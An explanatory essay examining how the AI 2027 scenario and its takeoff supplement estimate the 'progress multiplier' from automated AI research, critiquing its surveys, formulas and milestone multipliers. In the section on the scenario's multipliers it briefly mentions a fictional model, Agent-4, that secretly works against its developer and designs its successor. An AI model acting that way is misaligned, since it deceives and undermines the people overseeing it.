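# How AI scenarios use automated AI research to set the pace of progress

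## What is the progress multiplier, and why does it set the pace of a scenario?

An AI scenario is a forecast written as a dated story of what AI systems might become able to do and how companies, governments and the public might respond. Some scenarios reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, within a few years. Their speed depends on the assumption that AI systems will take over more and more of AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The progress multiplier measures this speedup as how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

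*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) builds its story on the progress multiplier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and they published it on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in steps of several months at first and then month by month through 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race to build stronger AI continues and one in which the leaders slow down. The five writers chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

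For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and scores on standard tests. From 2027 on, AI systems do enough of the research to change those trends, so the scenario needs a rule for how much. That rule determines whether OpenBrain's next system arrives after two months or two years. Much of the plot depends on this interval, which affects how long a rival has to steal a model and how long a safety team has to notice that something is wrong with it. AI 2027 is not confident in its rule, and says the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

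### Compute, software and the loop

A company can make its AI more capable by using more computing power ("compute") or by improving its software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn compute into capability. The research institute Epoch AI measures software progress by the compute it saves. On a graph of capability against training compute, a better method shifts the curve to the left, so a company can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the compute it already has. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software, which gives a common unit for both kinds of progress.

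The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year, and cites a 2024 study that found algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 2x to 6x a year. Because the two rates multiply, the share of growth that comes from algorithmic efficiency is the logarithm of its rate divided by the logarithm of the combined rate. That share runs from 30 percent to 53 percent across the study's range. Kokotajlo and colleagues used "about half", which is defensible but close to the top of the range.

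The split between compute and algorithms is also less clean than in this arithmetic. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers have to infer it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually count it as the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain, and that algorithmic gains so far have largely favoured large scales. Algorithms that help only in larger training runs would do little for the company that the progress multiplier describes, whose hardware is nearly fixed.

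The loop works by improving software. Suppose a company trains a model that can write and debug the code for experiments, and runs many copies of it as research staff. With the extra labour, its researchers test more ideas, waste fewer experiments, and find training methods that get more capability from the same chips. The company uses those methods to train its next model, which is better at research, so the next improvements come sooner. The research group Forethought simulates this loop, holding the compute for experiments constant while research labour rises in step with the quality of the software.

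Better AI can also improve chips, but a new chip design helps only after years of manufacturing and construction. A company can start using a better model almost immediately, which is why Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software. A software intelligence explosion occurs if AI-driven software progress makes capabilities grow very fast without more hardware. Chan and colleagues also list factors that work against this: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months regardless of how skilled the researchers are.

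In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander explains how the loop changes a scenario. Sceptics expect scarce compute to hold back AI progress, and slow factory building and regulation to hold back its use. They expect AI to improve gradually over decades, with each improvement automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, which allows further improvement. Kokotajlo and colleagues dispute the compute limit, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the compute they have.

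The idea behind the progress multiplier goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument doesn't include rates, and it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Modern versions start earlier, with AI that does part of the research.

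Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses an economic model of how AI research might automate itself to estimate rates of progress. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the supplement with most of the arithmetic behind the later part of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Davidson did not design his main model for the period after full automation. For that period, Davidson gave a 65 percent chance that software alone would sustain the acceleration, with a median gain of two to three orders of magnitude in effective compute if it did. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept his treatment of diminishing returns, including the returns parameter r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. But they were wary of relying too heavily on a mathematical model to predict jumps in what AI can do, and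 they organised their forecast around named levels of capability.

### Two projects, one without AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading company's research project. One uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms, and the other is not allowed to. They suggest that neither version should increase its total computing power or the size of its largest training run by more than about 1 percent. The multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI needs to match one week of progress by the version with AI. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027 with a model named Agent-2.

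The progress multiplier measures the speed of the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. A model that writes code a hundred times faster than a person therefore has a multiplier far below 100.

The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers, and a high one need not last. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human researchers, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI systems run out after 18 to 37 days.

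Even the project without AI has to use AI models, since they are what it studies. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it use them in a "static role", for instance as subjects of experiments or to generate training data by an established method, but not to think up, choose or carry out experiments. This distinction is hard to maintain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, faced the same problem with a related definition in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A reader objected that the training of reasoning models depends on other AI systems to produce data and grade answers. If the definition ruled that out, the reader argued, the method might not work at all, so even a rather weak model would count as providing an enormous speedup. Greenblatt replied that only work that employees do, or would otherwise do, should count, and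 conceded that this made the definition less precise.

The staff of the project without AI is also imagined, as the workforce OpenBrain would have had if its earlier growth had continued. If the comparison used the actual staff, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers whom AI had made redundant, with no change in the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their clarifications are inelegant. The larger difficulty is that no company runs the project without AI, so every multiplier, including one for the present day, can only be estimated.

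### Labour uplift, progress multiplier, overall speedup

Much confusion about AI's effect on research comes from treating three different quantities as one.

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes researchers and engineers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Greenblatt, April 2026) gives a usable test for it. Suppose a company could swap all its AI assistance for staff who work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the X at which the company would have no preference. Looser definitions give different numbers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed that uplift should be smallest on the tasks people did before AI and largest on the tasks they do now, with the gain in value somewhere between, because people shift towards tasks that AI makes quicker. For example, an engineer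 who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of a day has an enormous uplift on a task that was perhaps not worth doing.

The progress multiplier is normally lower than the labour uplift because software research needs experiments as well as people, and working four times as fast does not give staff more chips to run those experiments on.

Overall speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, including progress from added compute. It is lower still, because faster research does not by itself make the supply of compute grow faster. METR (2025) defined it for a forecasting survey as faster growth in effective compute, but found signs that some participants interpreted it differently.

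Converting between them takes a formula and two assumptions. Take a company with a labour uplift of 4x and an unchanged supply of experiment compute, the computing power it uses to test research ideas. Assume that software progress goes as the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute:

progress multiplier = √4 × √1 = 2

The two exponents of one half add up to 1 for a reason. A company whose staff worked four times as fast, with four times the experiment compute, would do the same research at four times the speed. Now assume that half of all AI progress comes from software. That half runs at 2x while the half from added compute runs as before:

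overall speedup = ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

A fourfold gain in productivity becomes a 50 percent gain in the pace of AI progress. At high multipliers the second term adds little (a multiplier of 100 gives an overall speedup of 50.5), so Kokotajlo and Lifland approximate the overall speedup by halving the multiplier.

Neither the square root nor the half is a measurement. The worked scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also uses the square root, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Greenblatt prefers an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, and finds 0.3 or 0.7 on labour somewhat plausible. Greenblatt's figure for software's share of progress rose from two fifths in the earlier post to two thirds in 2026. Here is what a 4x labour uplift becomes across those values.

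| Exponent on labour | Progress multiplier | Overall speedup if software is 2/5 of progress | If 1/2 | If 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 1.7x | 1.8x | 2.1x |

The same 4x speedup can mean that AI as a whole advances a fifth faster or twice as fast, depending more on the exponent than on the share.

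The confusion has practical consequences. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a staff survey that put the productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at 4x, and said around the same time that the effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling. The table shows that these could both be true, though Greenblatt doubted that 4x was strictly a labour uplift. The uplift needed for a doubling also depends on what is being doubled. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa (2026) calculated that doubling research speed takes a labour uplift of about 3.5x. Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole takes about 5.3x by Greenblatt's estimate, and 9x under the half-and-half assumptions above.

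Using the square root to estimate the multiplier becomes riskier as the uplift grows. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which labour substitutes less easily for compute, so progress approaches a ceiling when compute is fixed. With the values in its main illustration, a 4x labour uplift gives a multiplier of 1.9, close to the 2 that the square root gives. A 1,000x uplift gives about 10, compared with 32 from the square root, and the multiplier cannot exceed 32 however much labour is added. A forecast with multipliers in the hundreds therefore needs either a formula that limits progress less or a source of progress other than more labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

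### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland attach their multipliers to four levels of AI.

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder but 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers on 5 percent of its compute.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, choice of experiments included, with the same advantages in speed and number.
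- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the company's median researcher, by twice as many doublings in the value of the work.
- Superintelligence has a lead of that kind over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

Takeoff is the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 to the four levels of AI capability in this period. They estimate how long each step would take if only humans did the research on a fixed stock of hardware, then divide that time by the multiplier to get calendar time. Research that would take humans five years takes one year at a multiplier of 5 and about a week at 250.

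## Where do AI 2027's multipliers come from?

The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027. The table compares the multipliers in the scenario's text, published by the AI Futures Project, with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates in their supplement. After September, the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly works against OpenBrain and designs a successor, Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a line of models named Safer. DeepCent is OpenBrain's fictional Chinese rival.

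| Date in the story | AI system | Multiplier in the story | Multiplier in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 5 (superhuman coder) |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AI | 25 | 25 (superhuman AI researcher) |
| August 2027 | DeepCent's AI | 10 | |
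| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | none in the text | 250 (superintelligent AI researcher) |
| December 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | none in the text | 2,000 (superintelligence) |
| October 2027, slowdown ending | Agent-4 | 70 | |
| October 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-1 | 20 | |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Safer-3 | 200 | |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | DeepCent-1 | 150 | |

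These multipliers are small relative to the AI workforce behind them. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, but its research goes only 4 times as fast. In September, it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, each better at AI research than any person, and the multiplier is 50. A shortage of compute for experiments limits the multiplier in both cases, and most of the work in the supplement is an attempt to guess by how much.

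The story and the supplement do not always match. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, so its multiplier in March should be 5, but the story gives 4. In a note to the original text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writers call the 4 their "uncertain best guess" from the supplement's reasoning, but they use 5 later in the same text. Their list of milestones puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in August, but the chapter that introduces Agent-4 as one is set in September, when the multiplier has doubled to 50.

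The story's multipliers between milestones match the supplement fairly well. Kokotajlo and his co-writers assume that the multiplier rises exponentially as OpenBrain progresses from one milestone to the next. This gives 9.6 in June and about 36 in September, compared with 10 and 50 in the story. Some of the mismatch may be because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's timetable.

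### A superhuman coder: 5x

A superhuman coder takes over coding and running experiments, while the company's best scientists still decide what to try. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the total gain in coding, from both the speed and the number of AI coders, at about 100x. Experiments still take time to run, so the overall research gain depends on how a company could use nearly instant coding to get more out of its chips.

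The most important way is what Kokotajlo and Lifland call flexible prioritisation. Suppose a company gives its best team a fifth of its experiment compute. If it gave that team all of it, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. Once coding takes almost no time, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, and the team could go about 5 times as fast. The company can then use all its chips on whichever project matters most that week.

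Cheap engineering labour also lets teams redesign their work around smaller experiments, or move to research that needs little compute. They can check every experiment for bugs before it starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear, whereas now even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies often run overnight with nobody watching. They can also run more complex experiments that test several variables at once. But the research becomes less diverse, because copies of one AI share its blind spots.

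Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each factor a range. They later extended the list to the superhuman AI researcher, with ranges for the gain beyond what a superhuman coder provides.

| Factor | Superhuman coder | Further gain from a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
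| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better research taste from more workers | | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from better workers | | 1.5 to 5 |
| Resulting multiplier (90% interval) | 5.8 (3.4 to 10) | 417 (130 to 1,900), including the coder's multiplier |

None of these ranges is based on a survey or experiment. The geometric midpoints of the coder's five ranges do multiply to 5.8, but the interval of 3.4 to 10 is right only if the errors in the five guesses are independent. That seems unlikely, because most of the guesses concern how much more research a company can get from a fixed stock of chips when engineering labor is abundant. Someone who overestimates the gain from smaller experiments probably also overestimates the gain from wasting fewer of them. If all five guesses erred in the same direction, the range would run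 from 1.9 to 18.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded 5.8 down to 5x, which they describe as "just a guess", after listing reasons to go higher or lower. A superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, and the 5.8 estimate leaves out both. On the other hand, they may have missed some bottlenecks, and the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman AI researcher.

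### A superhuman AI researcher: 25x

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments, so humans have no research labour left to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated its multiplier in three ways: from the extended list of factors, from a hypothetical company they changed step by step, and from interviews with AI company staff.

The list gives 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this aside because it "feels too high", but the interviews provide a better reason. The interviewees estimated both the total speedup from a large AI workforce and the gains from particular sources, such as debugging, prioritising and smaller experiments. Their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5x, while the product of their separate estimates averaged about 14x (both are geometric means). People seem to overestimate when they multiply factors. One likely reason is that the gains overlap, since a company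 that stops an experiment early has less to save by making the same experiment smaller.

This is a problem for the superhuman coder's 5x multiplier, which comes only from a list of factors. If that list overestimates by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale as the interviewees' lists did, its 5.8 should be about 2.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland knew of this problem but corrected for it only slightly.

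#### The step-by-step estimate

Imagine that OpenBrain replaces every employee with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. The company has no more chips than before, so each copy has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of its own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a researcher with a tenth of the usual compute would work at 40 percent of the usual speed. They extend this to a thirtieth of the compute and get 22 percent:

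30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

Next they give the company 30 times as many of these fast workers. They multiply by 3 (with a range of 1.5 to 6), a figure they reached by brainstorming what the extra workers could do: watch each experiment and decide when to stop it, put far more thought into its design and analysis, and pursue work such as theory that needs few costly experiments. They multiply by 2.5 (1.25 to 5) for making every worker as good as the best researcher. Last comes a cut for lost diversity, which they "wildly guess" and which lies somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.95, or roughly 0.5 in the middle:

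7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

Their 90 percent interval runs from 8 to 139.

The first step has a small error. Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula gives 26 percent for a thirtieth of the compute, not 22, which would raise the final multiplier from 26 to about 29. The 40 percent figure matters more. In their summary table they attribute it to a survey, but the median answer in that survey was 60 percent. They lowered it because the respondents were AI safety researchers, whose work probably needs less compute than frontier research. Lowering the figure makes sense, but the size of the reduction is another guess. With 60 percent, the first step would give 14x and the final multiplier would be about 50.

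AI systems do not sleep, so one that works 30 times as fast as a person may do at least 60 times as much work in a full day. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason, but Kokotajlo would leave it at 7.

The step-by-step estimate looks moderate compared with the formulas in the previous section. Keeping 40 percent of the usual research speed on a tenth of the compute corresponds to exponents of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labour, close to Greenblatt's 0.45 and 0.55. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, or 900 times the labour, give a multiplier of 7 × 3 = 21x. Taking the square root of the labour increase would give 30x. But the formula in which fixed compute imposes a ceiling would give only about 10x, so anyone who finds it more plausible would halve the estimate.

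#### The interview estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland took the interviews, from March 2024, from a report by Davidson and others. Five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each staff member, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. They estimated how much faster AI capabilities would improve. Their answers ranged from about 1.5x to 20x, with a logarithmic average of about 5x.

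This is an overall speedup, so Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it to get a progress multiplier. They also multiplied by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees imagined copies of ordinary colleagues and a superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best:

5 × 2 × 2.5 = 25

Their simulation gave 24, with a 90 percent interval from 5 to 112.

#### Do the two estimates confirm each other?

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the estimates of 26 and 24 more reliable than the estimate of 417, and settled on 25. They were surprised that the two were so close, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

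Both estimates include the factor of 2.5 for better researchers. Dividing it out leaves about 10.4 and 9.6, so the shared factor did not produce the agreement. However, an error in that factor would change both estimates by the same proportion. If the true factor were 1.25, the low end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, both would fall to 12 or 13. If it were 5, the high end, both would be around 50.

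The two estimates also treat diversity differently, which is a more serious problem. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, a workforce as varied as the original staff. Superhuman AI researchers are mostly copies of one AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly halved the multiplier in the step-by-step estimate to account for this. They didn't do this for the interview estimate. The same cut would lower it from 24 to about 12, and the two estimates would then differ by a factor of two.

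A gap of that size would not be a concern. The two intervals are so wide that we should expect a larger gap about half the time, even if both methods were sound. For the same reason, finding almost no gap is mostly luck and adds little confidence to the estimate of 25.

The two estimates are also not independent because Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the adjustments in both. They wrote down their own guess before seeing the answers to their survey on better researchers, which is good practice, but they do not report doing this for the 40 percent, the 3x or the loss of diversity. Each of these could have moved the result by a factor of two. A range of 10 to 50 seems a fair reading of the evidence they had, and 25 is a reasonable choice within it.

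### Above the best humans: 250x and 2,000x

Multipliers above 25 require an AI with better research taste than any human. As the AI Futures Project explains in a note to the scenario, compute for experiments limits research so heavily that more speed and more copies can raise the multiplier only to about 25.

To put a number on this, Kokotajlo and Lifland used their survey of eight researchers. They had asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25x for all skills together and 3.25x for research taste alone. (The 2.5 in the estimates above is the square root of 6.25. A real company already employs a mixture of people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that raising everyone to the top would capture half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.) A superintelligent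 AI researcher is by definition two such steps above the best human, and they count only taste, because engineering no longer holds research back at that point:

25 × 3.25² ≈ 25 × 10 = 250

Squaring the ratio also squares any error in it. If the true ratio for taste were 2, the multiplier would be 100, and a ratio of 5 would make it 625.

The calculation also assumes that research taste can improve beyond that of the best human. Eight people compared colleagues they knew, and Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from those comparisons to a researcher who has never existed. They argue that taste among humans appears to have a long upper tail with no sign of flattening. The median researcher at a frontier company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher in the world, and possibly 10 times. The best researcher at the company has about 3 times the taste of the median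 one there. It would be a strange coincidence if the best person now alive were exactly at the limit of what is possible. They suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would probably produce somebody about 10 times better, and that minds need not resemble human ones. They believe choosing better experiments could eventually be worth 1,000x or more, though they call the reasoning about limits "highly speculative".

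The coincidence argument is a good argument against a ceiling just above the human range, but it gives much less reason to think that the next step up is worth as much as the last one. Researchers with good taste avoid experiments that would teach the company little. Once they avoid most of these, further improvement has to come from finding experiments that teach far more than any a human would have thought of. Such experiments may well exist, but a survey about the difference between median and excellent colleagues can't establish how many.

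Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a speedup of this size into parts. To reach 2,500x, AI systems might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. These gains could compound in principle, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement. This is another list of factors, and such lists tend to overshoot, but it shows how much has to go right.

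For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the 10x that separates a superintelligent AI researcher from a superhuman one. They guessed that the remaining distance was about 1.25 times as long. That would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18, and give a multiplier of roughly 4,400. They expected diminishing returns by this stage and reduced the 18 to 8:

250 × 8 = 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the scenario's multiplier keeps rising, reaching 1,000,000 by 2035. They say they spent little effort on that figure, since the story would go much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. Multipliers this large are also hard to interpret. Humans might never make some discoveries, and the multiplier for that kind of research would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland are not sure how to handle this, and suggest reading the million as a loose average over research where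 AI is 1,000 times faster and research where humans would get nowhere.

### How much can the surveys bear?

Everything above 5x depends partly on four small surveys.

| Who answered | Number | What they estimated | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers on Twitter | 185 | Speed of research with 10 times the compute | Median between 1.2x and 2x, towards the high end | Background for the 40 percent |
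| AI safety researchers on Slack | 6 | Speed with 10 times the compute, and with a tenth of it | Medians of 1.18x and 0.6x | 0.6x, lowered to 0.4x, in the step-by-step estimate |
| Current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 8 | Speed with all the best researchers, compared with all median ones | Medians of 6.25x, and 3.25x for taste alone | 25x, 250x and 2,000x |
| Current or former staff of frontier AI companies | 5 | Overall speedup from 30 copies of everyone at 30 times the speed | 1.5x to 20x, average about 5x | Interview estimate |

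The Twitter poll, the only large sample, contributes least because it asked about having more compute, whereas the calculation depends on the effect of having less. Kokotajlo and Lifland used it mainly as a sign that the Slack respondents depended less on compute than other researchers do. The question about less compute went only to the Slack group, and its six data points come from five answers, because one person gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work. The answers ranged from 0.2x to no slowdown, which the formula converts to a first step of between about 3x and 30x.

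With samples this small, a median tells you little about what the wider group believes. If the five interviewees had been a random sample of frontier AI staff, the range from their lowest answer to their highest, 1.5x to 20x, would have a 94 percent chance of containing the median view of all such staff. After Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustments, that range becomes about 8x to 100x. To their credit, they used an interval about this wide for the interviews.

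The samples were also not random. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the eight researchers as "some of our friends". Friends of people who forecast fast AI progress may share their outlook, and researchers may overrate how much depends on talented researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top staff as evidence that talent matters so much. High pay does suggest that one excellent person is worth a great deal to a company, but it also reflects competition between companies, and it does not show what would happen if everyone sharing the same chips were equally excellent.

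The forecast depends more on these eight people than on anyone else. Their answers supply the factor of 2.5 within the 25, the factor of 10 between 25 and 250, and the basis for the factor of 8 between 250 and 2,000. Together these factors multiply to 200, so without them the final multiplier would be 10 instead of 2,000.

Small samples are common in this field, partly because few people know how frontier research works and fewer are allowed to talk about it. METR's pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction, about a possible speedup of more than 3x. More respondents would reduce the sampling error, but they would still have to imagine a workplace that nobody has seen. The wording of a question can also matter more than the number of respondents. The AI Futures Project's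 *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The interviewees' estimates show the same effect on a smaller scale, shifting from 5x to 14x depending on whether they judged the whole or its parts.

The surveys give some support to the claim that scarce compute would limit the speedup from a 900-fold increase in labour to perhaps 10x or a few tens. People who do the work held that view, and it roughly agrees with formulas economists use. But the surveys cannot distinguish 15x from 40x, and they contain almost no information about AI systems with better research taste than any human. The 250x and 2,000x multipliers are best read as extrapolations from the pattern among human researchers, and nobody has tested whether that pattern continues.

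Kokotajlo and Lifland called their polls informal and "better than nothing". They also said they lacked the time to each estimate every parameter separately, so the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation. However, their simulation fixes the multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, so the wide intervals around them do not affect the range of dates it produces.

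## How do the multipliers produce a takeoff of about one year?

The takeoff forecast combines the multipliers with estimates of the human-only time, which is how long each step would take without AI's help. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates add up to 118 human-only years between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, and the multipliers reduce this to less than one year.

| Step | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time, median (80% interval) |
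|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 5.6) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to more than 100) |

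(The supplement gives 56 years where the table has 5.6. That looks like a misprint, because 380 human-only years at those multipliers take about 6 calendar years, and the supplement's own range of dates for the milestone ends in 2034.)

### Where the human-only times come from

No survey supports these times. In *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Lifland called them the biggest weakness of the method because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the estimates, and Lifland extrapolated the rest from those.

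Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might lack to become a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15 percent chance that it lacks almost nothing, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They gave a 25 percent chance to a gap that new training environments could close without extra compute, for example by having the AI manage a team of coding agents or predict the results of experiments. Human engineers might need about 2 years to build and test these environments. They gave another 30 percent to a gap that requires environments with much more compute, so researchers would first have to make training more efficient. The last 30 percent was for a scientific obstacle, such as a training method that needs too much data. They guessed that the compute-heavy case would take about 5 years and the scientific one also about 5, with a range of 2 to 15.

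Combining the cases gives a median of about 4 years when the gap is not zero. The upper end should be closer to 13 years than 10, but this barely changes the rest of the forecast.

The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI researchers better by the same factor. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition twice as far above a superhuman one as that one is above the company's median researcher, so humans would need twice as many doublings of effort to get there. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the field would have done about 10 years' worth of research, at its 2025 pace, by the time AI matched the median researcher, and that humans would need 5 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher. This takes cumulative effort from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Twice as many doublings means a factor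 of 1.5², or 2.25:

15 × 2.25 − 15 ≈ 19

The squaring also explains the wide interval. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the 5 years was 1 to 25. With 1 year, the same calculation gives 11 × 1.1² − 11 = 2.3 years, and with 25 it gives 35 × 3.5² − 35, or nearly 400 years. Doubling the 5 years to 10 would raise the result from 19 years to 60.

They measured the remaining distance to superintelligence in jumps, each as large as the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They counted a bit less than one jump for surpassing the best people in the whole field instead of those at one company, and about half a jump for extending this from AI research to every other cognitive task. They raised the total from 1.25 to 1.5, apparently to allow for steeper diminishing returns. Each jump multiplies cumulative effort by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply it by about 3.4. Starting from 34 years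 of cumulative effort, humans would need about 80 more years. The simulation, which draws the inputs from their full ranges, has a median of 95 years.

The number of jumps is an exponent, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave it a range of 0.3 to 7.5. With 7.5 jumps and everything else at its median, humans would need about 15,000 years. If an earlier step is also slow, the figure rises towards a million. They thought that upper end was probably too high, though progress on fixed hardware could conceivably slow that much. The million years is better read as a result of the formula than as anyone's judgment about research.

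### From 118 years to ten months

Dividing a human-only time by a multiplier is valid only if both refer to the same stage of research. Lifland explained to Filan that they do, because the multiplier compares AI with humans who are working on the same system and have the same discoveries left to make. The human-only time already includes the effect of diminishing returns. If the software were close to its limits, humans would make almost no progress, so even an AI with a multiplier of a million would make little. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion forecast for the period before the superhuman coder, instead applied the multiplier to the trend in software progress. Lifland later recognised that this left out diminishing returns.

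In the forecast, the multiplier also rises exponentially during each step. Suppose a step would take humans H years and the multiplier goes from a to b. When the company has done a fraction x of the work, the multiplier is a × (b/a)^x. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives

calendar time = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

H/a is how long the step would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value. The rest of the formula accounts for the time saved as the multiplier rises.

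| Step to | H/a | Factor for the rising multiplier | Calendar time | Effective multiplier over the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4/5 = 0.80 years | 0.50 | 0.40 years | 10 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19/25 = 0.76 years | 0.39 | 0.30 years | 64 |
| Superintelligence | 95/250 = 0.38 years | 0.42 | 0.16 years | 594 |

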